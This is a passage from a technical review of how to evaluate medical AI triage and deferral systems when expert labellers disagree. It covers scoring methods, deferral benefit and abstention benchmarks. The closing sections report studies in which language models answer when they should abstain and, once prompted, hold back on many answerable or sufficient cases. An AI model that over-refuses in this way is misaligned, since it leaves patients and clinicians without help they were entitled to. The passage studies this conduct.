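Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain why with a coin toss. Suppose a fraction *p* of experts would give the majority's answer on a certain kind of case. One more expert from the same profession then matches the majority label with probability *p*, like a weighted coin landing heads. Over *N* such cases:

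expected accuracy = p

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

If *p* is 0.6, a competent new clinician should match the label on about 60 messages in 100, give or take 5. The chance of matching 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000. If *p* is 0.9, the same clinician will almost certainly match at least 80. Someone who tosses a fair coin matches about 50 in both cases, so the clinician's measured advantage over guessing shrinks from 40 points to 10 as *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

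Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings. Three other radiologists, who had not helped set the labels, had an average accuracy of 0.95 where the five were unanimous and 0.63 where they split three to two, close to what the model predicts. The table compares the three with Gemini 3, an older Google model, on three of the findings.

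| Accuracy of radiologists / Gemini 3 | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Unanimous | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Lung opacity | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.72 |

On support devices, the radiologists outscored the model by 26 points on the unanimous images but by only 5 on the most disputed ones. A test set made up mostly of disputed images would have hidden most of the model's weakness.

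Some models had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than the radiologists on the disputed images of support devices in Elangovan and colleagues' evaluation, but this is not evidence that the models read the images better. The four models averaged 0.76 and the radiologists 0.72. The majority label was "device present" on 29 of those 50 images, so a program that always gave that answer would score 0.73, also more than the radiologists.

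The coin-toss model also helps separate slips from lasting disagreement. When a panel splits four to one, the model predicts that outsiders will match the majority 80% of the time. They matched it 79% of the time for an enlarged heart and 90% for support devices. The higher rate for support devices suggests that the lone dissenter had often missed something.

### Reporting results by level of agreement

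Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases, the number of labels per case and the share of positive cases. They count an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way.

Scoring the unanimous images separately can change how a model compares with radiologists. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's F1 was within 0.02 of the radiologists' over all the images but 0.35 below theirs on the unanimous ones. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so a few different answers would have changed the gap a good deal.

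Their test on about 200,000 mammograms is less convincing because it had no outside doctor. They simulated one by drawing answers at random from the opinions that had set the label, so the simulated doctor scored a perfect 1.00 wherever the real doctors agreed.

Reporting results by level of expert agreement shows which system performs better on cases where experts agree. But a deferral system would mostly decide those cases itself, and the comparison remains weak on the cases it should consider deferring.

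Developers can also include the vote shares in the score. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) count a message that three of five clinicians called urgent as 0.6 of an urgent message and 0.4 of a non-urgent one. Under majority labels, AUROC does not penalize a model for ranking this message above one that all five called urgent, whereas their soft version does. On several X-ray and skin-image tasks, using the soft version changed which of four models came first. In a test of methods for finding mislabelled images, the second-placed method fell almost to last. Lionetti and colleagues urge developers to publish every annotator's labels, because nobody can calculate the soft scores from majority labels alone.

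### Four ways to score the answers

The simplest alternative to scoring against the full panel's vote is to hold out one expert at a time. An evaluator removes one clinician, scores both that clinician and the system against the rest of the panel, and repeats this for every clinician. The comparison is fair because neither helped set the label. If the system matches the remaining clinicians as often as the held-out clinicians do, it agrees with the panel about as well as a member would.

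That doesn't make a system as accurate as a member. In the earlier example of a profession that splits 60 to 40, a system that always answers "urgent" matches a randomly chosen clinician more often than a colleague would, because it always gives the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The discrepancy ratio is open to the same objection. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, evaluate a model by its disagreement with experts, allowing for how much the experts disagree with each other. In its simplest form, the comparison is

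ratio = (disagreement between system and expert) / (disagreement between two experts)

so a value below 1 means that the system departs from an expert's answer less often than a second expert would. For two categories, suppose that a share *q* of experts favours one answer and the system always gives it. The ratio is then (1 − *q*) / 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 1/(2*q*). This is below 1 whenever *q* is more than one half.

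In the earlier example, three clinicians in five overlook veiled hints of suicide. A system that misses every veiled emergency gets a ratio of 1/(2 × 0.6), or 0.83, and seems better than a typical clinician. Lovchinsky and colleagues report that their models exceeded the best human experts on two medical-imaging tasks. The models may well have been excellent, but agreeing closely with a group of experts can't show that they were more accurate than its best member.

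The third method, uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, accounts for the chance that a panel's majority view differs from the profession's. Stutz and colleagues developed it in their study of uncertain ground truth. A statistical model generates many versions of expert opinion that are compatible with the labels, and the score is the share of those versions in which the system's answer includes the leading category.

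A simple version for the clinic assumes that every possible split of the profession is equally likely before the vote. A three-to-two vote for "urgent" then gives a 66% chance that most clinicians would say "urgent", so that answer earns 0.66 points instead of 1. It would earn 0.89 with a four-to-one vote and 0.98 with a unanimous one.

In one of the skin cases, six dermatologists were split mainly between melanoma and a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. The usual weighting ranks hemangioma narrowly first. Two classifiers each listed three possible conditions, and both lists included hemangioma, so both would normally count as right. Only the second classifier also listed melanoma, and its uncertainty-adjusted score was 1.00, compared with 0.70 for the first.

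Stutz and colleagues found that the leading condition was uncertain in at least a quarter of all cases in the dataset. One classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which version of expert opinion they treated as the truth. When they also required the second and third conditions to match, accuracy fell sharply and the classifiers' ranking changed.

The score depends on how the statistical model represents the experts. On the same case, a second model gave the first classifier a score of 0.52 instead of 0.70. Evaluators also have to decide how much to trust each label. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels.

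The score also reflects doubt about which answer leads, not how divided the experts are. If 600 of 1,000 clinicians answer "urgent" and 400 disagree, "urgent" is almost certainly the leading answer and earns nearly full credit. This matters because extra labels would not fix missing information or inconclusive images, which two dermatologists blamed for most of the disagreement when they discussed the least certain skin cases.

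### Latent-class models and their assumptions

The fourth method estimates accuracy instead of agreement. An evaluator can add the AI system as one more rater in a latent-class model, such as Dawid and Skene's, and estimate the system's sensitivity and specificity. As before, the estimates depend on the assumption that raters make mistakes independently.

With three raters and two categories, no one can test that assumption from the votes, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains. There are eight possible patterns of votes, and their frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of urgent messages and two error rates for each rater. Estimating them uses all seven numbers, which leaves none to test the assumption.

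The veiled emergencies show that a model can fit the votes perfectly and still be wrong about which clinicians are right. Suppose only clinicians A, B and D label the 100 messages. All three call the 40 open emergencies urgent and the 40 routine messages non-urgent, but only D correctly calls the 20 veiled emergencies urgent. The model fits these votes perfectly if we assume that A and B never make mistakes and that D raises false alarms on a third of non-urgent messages.

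Five raters supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, so an evaluator can check the fit. If D and E raised false alarms independently, about 7 of the 60 supposedly non-urgent messages would be flagged by both and about 27 by only one. In the example, both flag the same 20 and neither flags any of the other 40. The evaluator would learn that the independence assumption is false, but not which clinicians are mistaken.

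Passing the check doesn't prove independence either. If all five clinicians overlook the same emergencies, their votes look like ordinary agreement. An AI system trained on their labels will probably overlook those emergencies too, and the latent-class model will estimate that the system is highly accurate. Some latent-class models allow for correlated mistakes, and *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) examines two families of them in simulations. But models that allow for correlated mistakes have more unknowns, and a small panel may not provide enough votes to estimate them.

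### Would other raters choose a different system?

A clinic often has to choose between systems, and its choice may depend on which raters were on the panel. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines a ranking's stability as its average similarity to the rankings produced by random subsets of the raters. It measures similarity with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If a subset's ranking swaps the first two of three systems, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is 0.33.

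Their method estimates each rater's error rates much as Dawid and Skene's does, but it doesn't reduce the result to a single label. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.7 of a point, so one changed vote is less likely to move a whole point from one system to another.

The main test used 65 raters' judgments of six chatbots. The average standard deviation of a chatbot's rank across subsets of raters was 0.259 with majority voting, 0.223 with Dawid and Skene's model and 0.197 with STABLEVAL. On two other datasets, all three methods were perfectly stable, but each dataset compared only two systems. On a set of 39 medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.587 compared with 0.503 for the other two methods. STABLEVAL needs enough labels to estimate how each rater behaves, and a clinic with a small panel may not have them.

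Bonagiri and colleagues also overstate the instability of majority voting when they say it is bound to be unstable if a single vote decides even one item. That item must also be able to change the order of two systems, which requires the systems' scores to be close. The perfect stability on two of their own datasets suggests that a one-vote margin alone is not enough.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. An alphabetical list of the systems, for example, would stay the same whichever clinicians were included. An unstable ranking is a useful warning, though. If leaving out one clinician reverses the clinic's choice between two systems, the result depends on that clinician's views as much as on the systems.

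### Did deferral help?

None of these scores measures whether the system was right to defer the messages it did. Suppose a clinic tests a system on 1,000 messages. The panel is unanimous on 800, and the system answers 780 of them correctly. The panel splits three to two on the other 200, and the system matches the majority on 120. It defers 150 of the disputed messages and decides the remaining 850 messages itself.

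| What the clinic counts | Matches with the panel's label |
|---|---|
| All messages, with no deferral | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) |
| Only the 850 messages the system keeps | 810 of 850 (95.3%) |
| All messages, if the receiver matches 60% of those deferred | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) |
| All messages, if the receiver matches 70% of those deferred | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |

Excluding the deferred messages from the calculation raises accuracy by 5.3 points before anyone has decided them. If the receiver is no more accurate on them than the system would have been, the clinic's 150 reviews do not improve overall accuracy.

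*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that how often a model abstains doesn't show whether it withholds the answers that are likely to be wrong. It recommends better tests, including risk–coverage curves, a check that errors are more common among the withheld answers, and a measure of what physicians' review adds. The clinic's system would easily pass the check on errors, since its answer would differ from the label on 40% of the deferred messages and only 4.7% of the others. It could still fail the last test if physicians' review added little.

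Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, measure that benefit directly by subtracting the model's accuracy on the deferred cases from the human's accuracy on the same cases. If the clinic's receiver matches 70%, the benefit on those cases is 10 points. The whole system gains 1.5 points because it defers only 15% of the messages. A small overall gain can therefore come from a large benefit on a few cases or a slight benefit on many.

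For tweets labelled for hate speech, people were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the model on the 10% of cases it deferred. For photographs of galaxies, deferral lowered accuracy when the model kept less than 70% of the cases, but had an estimated benefit of 7 to 10 points when it kept 80% or 90%. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation for the galaxy photographs. However, they corrected for 665 statistical tests, and missing such a strict significance threshold doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

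Their calculation needs the model's answer on every deferred case, so a clinic should have its system record an answer even when it hands the message over. If a supplier's software doesn't reveal these answers, the clinic can compare messages just above and just below the deferral threshold. These messages should be similar, so a sudden change in accuracy at the threshold is probably due to whether the model or a person decided them. This method, regression discontinuity, estimates the benefit only near the threshold and needs many messages there. Most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real data were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

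In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) prove that if a classifier abstains by a fixed rule and its withheld answers are missing, no one can determine how accurate those answers would have been, because they could be arbitrarily bad. If the classifier abstains partly at random, evaluators can estimate that accuracy from the answers it releases.

### Who checks the receiver?

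Palomba and colleagues assume that the correct labels are known. In a clinic, the receiver's decision often becomes the official record, so an evaluator who treats the record as the truth will always find the receiver right. Someone else has to judge the same messages without seeing that decision.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained 25 image classifiers on skin lesions and collected images that every tested classifier got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then judged 190 of these images and 80 that the classifiers had got right. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis had a kappa of 0.61 on the images the classifiers got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong. Their agreement with each other also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275.

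Poor image quality explains part of this, since the dermatologists had trouble with 18 blurred or otherwise poor images. Wrong labels could also explain some of it, because good classifiers and good dermatologists will both seem to fail if the recorded diagnosis is mistaken. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a person will correctly diagnose the cases the AI gets wrong, particularly if the person sees the same image.

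Assuming that mistakes are independent can also make a combined system look much safer than it is. Suppose a classifier and a nurse each miss 10% of emergencies, and a message counts as safe only if both clear it. Together they miss 1% of emergencies if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) warns that ignoring dependence between tests biases estimates of their combined accuracy. The clinic should measure how often both miss the same emergency instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

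### What the labels can establish

When no one can say which side of a dispute is right, an evaluator can still calculate the best and worst possible results. The clinic's system decided 850 messages itself, 50 of which were disputed. It answered 780 of the other 800 correctly.

- If it was wrong on all 50 disputed messages, its accuracy was 780/850, or 91.8%.
- If it was right on all 50, its accuracy was 830/850, or 97.6%.

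Leaving out the disputed messages gives an accuracy of 780/800, or 97.5%. That is almost at the top of the range, and about what the system would score if it were right on 49 of the 50 disputed messages. The range depends on the 800 unanimous labels being correct, so the true accuracy could fall outside it if all five clinicians made the same mistake.

When the system and receiver are scored together, any of their decisions on the 200 disputed messages could be right or wrong, so their accuracy lies between 78% and 98%. The range would be the same without deferral. The receiver may have decided the 150 deferred messages much better than the system would have, but the panel's split votes can't show this.

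Bounds can be more informative when the clinic compares two systems. Suppose a second system decides the same 850 messages and answers 770 of the 800 undisputed ones correctly. Its accuracy is between 90.6% and 96.5%, a range that overlaps the first system's. But if the two systems differ on only 10 of the disputed messages, the other 40 can't affect the comparison. The first system leads by 10 correct answers on the undisputed messages and can fall behind by at most 10 on the disputed ones, so it is at least as accurate whichever clinicians are right.

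### A protocol for the clinic

No single test can replace a gold standard, but several together can answer most of what the clinic needs to know.

| Part of the evaluation | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent panels | How well the system and the receiver agree with other experts | Whether those experts are right |
| Blind audits of messages the system kept | How often experts would have overruled it | Mistakes the auditors share with it |
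| Cost curves under each expert's labels | Whether the choice of system depends on whose judgement counts | Whose judgement should count |
| Random deferral at equal coverage | Whether the rule chooses messages better than chance | Whether the receiver decides them correctly |
| Results for subgroups | Who gains from deferral and who doesn't | Why, or anything precise about small groups |
| Later outcomes | Whether some decisions were wrong in fact | What would have happened after the opposite decision |

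The panel members should label messages independently, and the panel should exclude the receiver and anyone who labelled the training data. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 labels can give reproducible results if the number of raters per case suits the measure, but that a poor balance between cases and raters can give misleading results even with more labels. The clinic might collect one label from a randomly chosen clinician on each of 1,000 messages to estimate average agreement with the profession, but five labels on each of 200 messages would be better for finding out which messages are disputed.

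Auditors should receive a random sample of kept messages mixed with deferred ones, with the system's answers removed so that they can't tell which messages were kept. The sample has to be large because serious misses are rare. If auditors find no missed emergencies among 300 kept messages, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 in every 10,000.

To draw the cost curves, the clinic calculates the average cost at each level of coverage, first using clinician A's labels as the truth, then B's, and so on. The earlier costs were 5 for a missed emergency, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. On the 100 messages with 20 veiled emergencies, a system that always follows the majority costs nothing under A's labels and 1.00 per message under D's. If it instead defers the 20 veiled messages to a reviewer who marks them all urgent, the cost is 0.30 under A's labels and 0.10 under D's.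 Deferral therefore adds 0.30 per message if A is right and saves 0.90 if D is right, a tradeoff that an average over the five clinicians would hide.

Random deferral provides a baseline for judging the deferral rule. Suppose the receiver in the example of 1,000 messages matches the label on 95% of undisputed messages and 70% of disputed ones. If the clinic deferred 150 messages at random, it would expect 900 matches, the same as with no deferral. The system's choice of messages gives 915, so the whole gain of 15 comes from the rule. The clinic should average over many random draws, since a single draw could produce unusually many matches by chance.

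In Palomba and colleagues' X-ray data, when the model kept 80% of the images, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 26 points for men. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. These results don't establish Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women, because a smaller or noisier sample of women could produce the same pattern. To support it, they would have to test the difference between the two effects.

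The clinic should also define its groups by facts it knew beforehand, such as age or language. Stutz and colleagues point out that the group of "high-risk" cases, on which developers often report accuracy, is poorly defined when experts disagree about the diagnosis. In most of their skin cases, the dermatologists' opinions supported more than one level of risk. A system tested only on cases that the majority called high-risk would not be penalized for missing a melanoma that the majority also missed.

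Later outcomes are the best check on deferral, though some outcomes are also matters of judgement. In the melanoma study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the expert panel disagreed with the local pathologists' diagnosis of the same tissue in 14.9% of cases. A biopsy result from one pathologist is better evidence than a photograph, but other experts may still dispute it.

Outcomes at the clinic are also hard to interpret because a review can prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed. The clinic could address this by randomly choosing some kept messages for an extra review and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. No patient would lose a review, but the comparison would need a large sample. If serious harm follows one kept message in 1,000 and a review would halve that risk, the clinic would need about 47,000 messages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

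## Do language models hold back on cases that experts dispute?

The clinic's system has so far returned a category and a confidence score. A language model returns free text, so it can hold back in several ways. Suppose a patient writes to a chatbot that their family would be better off without them. The model might:

- ask a question, such as whether the patient has a plan;
- refuse to judge how urgent the message is;
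- hedge, by calling the message "probably not urgent" and adding that this is uncertain;
- refer the patient to a nurse or a crisis line.

A test that counts questions, refusals, hedged answers and referrals all as "abstaining" can't show whether the model chose the right one. Asking a question can bring in a missing fact, but it won't settle a disagreement among clinicians who already have all the facts. Refusing may leave the patient with no one to turn to. A hedged answer still gives the patient something to act on, and a referral helps only if someone responds to it.

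Tests also differ in what they count as abstaining. Suppose a model replies that a patient most likely has moderate depression, but that this is uncertain and needs further evaluation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) would probably count this as an abstention, because its definition includes answers with enough caveats. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) would count it as a diagnosis, because the reply names one condition as the most likely.

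### Missing evidence and contested evidence

Evidence is missing when the record lacks a fact that could decide the case, such as whether the patient has pills at home. It is contested when experts have the full record and still disagree.

Software can easily confuse missing evidence with conflicting evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, describe a system that checks scientific claims against sentences from published research. It breaks a claim into conditions and gives each condition two scores from 0 to 1, one for the sentence that supports it most and one for the sentence that contradicts it most. For a claim with a single condition, the system's confidence is the difference between these scores. If no sentence bears on the claim, both scores might be 0.05. If one sentence firmly supports it and another firmly contradicts it, both might be 0.9.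 The system has zero confidence in both cases and abstains, although only the claim without evidence obviously calls for a wider search.

### General tests of abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that the models should not have answered outright. Some of these lacked necessary details, some rested on false assumptions, and some had no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall was lowest, at times near zero, on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

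Training models to reason at length made them more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. The table compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, built on it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

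Kirichenko and colleagues summarise this as a 24% drop, meaning an average loss of 24 percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained more often, with a recall of 0.66. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain explicitly. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model.

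Kirichenko and colleagues found that models rarely abstained when they should have answered. But in a smaller rerun with Llama 3.1 8B, reported on Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench* page, overall precision was 0.542, so nearly half of the abstentions were on answerable questions.

Two of the datasets come close to testing how models handle contested evidence. One contains moral dilemmas with no generally accepted answer, and the other includes a set of controversial questions. A model that presents several perspectives on these counts as abstaining. In the rerun, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 47% of the ambiguous dilemmas. However, the disagreement here is among people in general, and no panel of experts has examined and labelled these dilemmas and questions.

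### Psychiatric notes revealed in stages

Presacan and colleagues tested newer models on Safe-Psych, a collection of 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. Each note has up to five sections, which the model receives in order: symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, psychiatric examination, psychological examination and other relevant diagnoses. After each section, the model either gives a diagnosis, which ends the case, or requests more information and receives the next section.

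Two psychiatrists independently read every note in full. Each decided whether the note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which one and from which section onwards. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about whether a note supported a diagnosis or which diagnosis it supported. When the first two psychiatrists disagreed only about the section, the researchers used the earlier section.

The researchers then derived a correct action for each stage. If the third of five sections was the first to support a diagnosis, the correct action was to clarify at the first two stages and diagnose at the last three. If the whole note was insufficient, it was to clarify at the first four stages and abstain at the fifth. Because the psychiatrists had already read the full note, they may have judged the evidence sufficient earlier than they would have on the ward.

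The psychiatrists agreed about sufficiency on 90.4% of notes, with a kappa of 0.593. But they agreed that a note was insufficient for about 9% of notes and disagreed on about 10%, so when at least one of them found a note insufficient, the other agreed less than half the time.

When both psychiatrists found the evidence sufficient, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time, the same broad group of disorders 89.5% and the same full diagnostic code 79.9%. Agreement was 92.4% for moderate recurrent depression but 36.7% for unspecified acute psychosis. The high agreement on depression contrasts with the results of the DSM-5 trials, perhaps because these psychiatrists read the same notes, which typically included scores from standard tests.

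The next table shows how often four models held back when given the full note and told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Held back on insufficient notes | Held back on sufficient notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 76.0% | 58.3% | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.9% | 14.5% | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 31.1% | 20.7% | 10.4 points |
| Med42 8B, a medical model | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.6 points |

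A model that abstained at random would have a difference of zero. Mistral missed the fewest insufficient notes mainly because it abstained on most notes of any kind. Presacan and colleagues conclude that telling models to abstain replaces one kind of error with another.

When models received the sections one at a time with a plain request for a diagnosis, they usually diagnosed too early. After the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of the cases where it should have, and GPT-5.4 in about a quarter. The models may have diagnosed early partly because they were asked for a diagnosis and a code. A prompt that encouraged questions made early diagnoses much less common, but left many patients with no diagnosis. Diagnoses made at the right stage were more accurate than premature ones.

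Longer reasoning made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It wrongly diagnosed 24.2% of insufficient notes without reasoning, 18.9% with a short reasoning budget and 23.2% with a long one.

### What happens to the disputed notes?

Safe-Psych measures how models handle missing evidence, but its scoring penalises them for holding back on most of the notes that two psychiatrists disagreed about. The published error rates imply that 95 notes counted as insufficient, about as many as both psychiatrists had already called insufficient. Unless the scores leave out the 100 or so disputed notes, the senior psychiatrist must have ruled that nearly all of them were sufficient.

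On roughly 170 other notes, both psychiatrists were ready to diagnose but chose different codes. The scoring treats "diagnose" as the correct action for these notes, so abstaining counts as an error. Yet models were prompted to abstain if the evidence was "consistent with multiple plausible diagnoses", which describes many of these notes. A model that abstained on exactly the notes that divided the psychiatrists would be marked wrong on between 20% and 28% of sufficient notes, a higher rate of wrongful abstention than GPT-5.4's 14.5%.

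Presacan and colleagues report that models' diagnoses were less accurate on disputed notes. They do not report how often the models held back on those notes, which a developer of a deferral system would need to know.

### Suicide-risk ratings with one main rater

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether models can grade suicide risk. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis and sorted them into four levels:

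- *indicator*: the post mentions suicide but shows no clear personal risk;
- *ideation*: the writer is in serious distress or passively wishes to die;
- *behavior*: the writer is considering a method or has the means;
- *attempt*: the writer describes a past or imminent attempt.

Kim, a psychiatrist, labelled every post. Two psychiatrists from Kim's department independently relabelled a random 20, and Kim rated those again. Weighted kappa was between 0.938 and 0.957 for each pair of raters, although each pair differed on two or three of the 20 posts. Kappa can be high despite these differences because they were all by one level, and this version of kappa counts a one-level disagreement only a ninth as heavily as a three-level one. But one level can change the response, which in Kim's scheme is planned follow-up for ideation and prompt evaluation for behavior. With only 20 posts, the true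 rate of disagreement could be anywhere from a few per cent to about a third.

The table compares a commercial moderation service with language models prompted with definitions of the four levels. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the levels, and the last column is the F1 for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones.

| System | Macro F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.395 | 0.860 |
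| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.505 | 0.789 |

Clinical framing appears to help with grading. Haiku's macro F1 was 42% higher than that of the moderation service, which placed 69 of the 123 behavior posts in the attempt level. But Haiku and the service are different systems and were also given different instructions. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they needed to test the same models without the definitions to isolate the effect of the framing.

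Framing did not help with the simpler task of identifying high-risk posts. A program that called every post high-risk would have a high-risk F1 of 0.787, higher than Fable 5 and about the same as GPT-5.5. However, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level when in doubt raised its F1 from 0.776 to 0.818.

Asking Haiku for step-by-step reasoning lowered its macro F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435, but raised its accuracy on 405 short statements written by clinicians from 72.1% to 76.5%.

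Kim also wrote the definitions and the prompt, and did so before labelling the posts, so the labels didn't shape the prompt. But a prompt and labels from the same person will tend to match. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with Kim, and another psychiatrist's labels might produce a different ranking. The test also required every model to choose a level, so it can't show whether any would have held back.

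### Physicians disagree about holding back, too

Borgohain and Mariathas cite 55% to 75% agreement between physicians who judged whether replies met the criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. An AI grader agreed with the physicians about as often. That range seems to conflict with the 22.5% disagreement rate given earlier, which implies about 77% agreement. The lower range probably comes from F1 scores, which give more weight to the less common "not met" verdicts. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is somewhat below 0.4.

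Some criteria concern holding back. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context, the highest rate of any group of criteria, and on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. The rate was lowest for hedging, at 19.2%. Developers who train a model to ask questions or make referrals at the right time will therefore often lack an agreed standard for when it should do so.

Physicians did not disagree more when a medical question was open. They can agree that medicine has no settled answer, and they may then also agree that a good reply should admit it. Shared uncertainty among experts is easier to test than a dispute in which each side is confident.

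The successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, each with criteria written by physicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). At least three physicians adjudicated every case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Adjudication gives each case a single standard, so the score measures how well a model meets that standard, not whether it recognises a case that divided the physicians.

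### Does any test measure contested evidence well?

| Test | Missing evidence | Contested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Yes, including medical questions without patient details | Only through moral and controversial questions |
| Safe-Psych | Yes, stage by stage | No, since holding back on most disputed notes counts as an error |
| *Beyond the Flag* | No, since models must choose a level | No, for the same reason |
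| HealthBench | Partly, through criteria about seeking context | Not directly, since physicians judge the replies and not the patients' cases |

None of these four tests measures well whether models hold back when experts disagree about a complete record. The failure to abstain when a record is incomplete is well documented, at least for models up to early 2026.

Researchers could run a first test on Safe-Psych's notes if they had both psychiatrists' original labels. Among the 850 or so notes that both psychiatrists found sufficient, they could compare how often a model holds back on the 170 where the diagnoses differed and on the 680 where they matched. For a model that holds back about as often as GPT-5.4, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of eight or nine percentage points. The researchers should score questions, refusals, hedges and referrals separately, because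 more questions on the disputed notes would suggest that the model treats a dispute as missing information, and more referrals would suggest that it passes the decision to a person.
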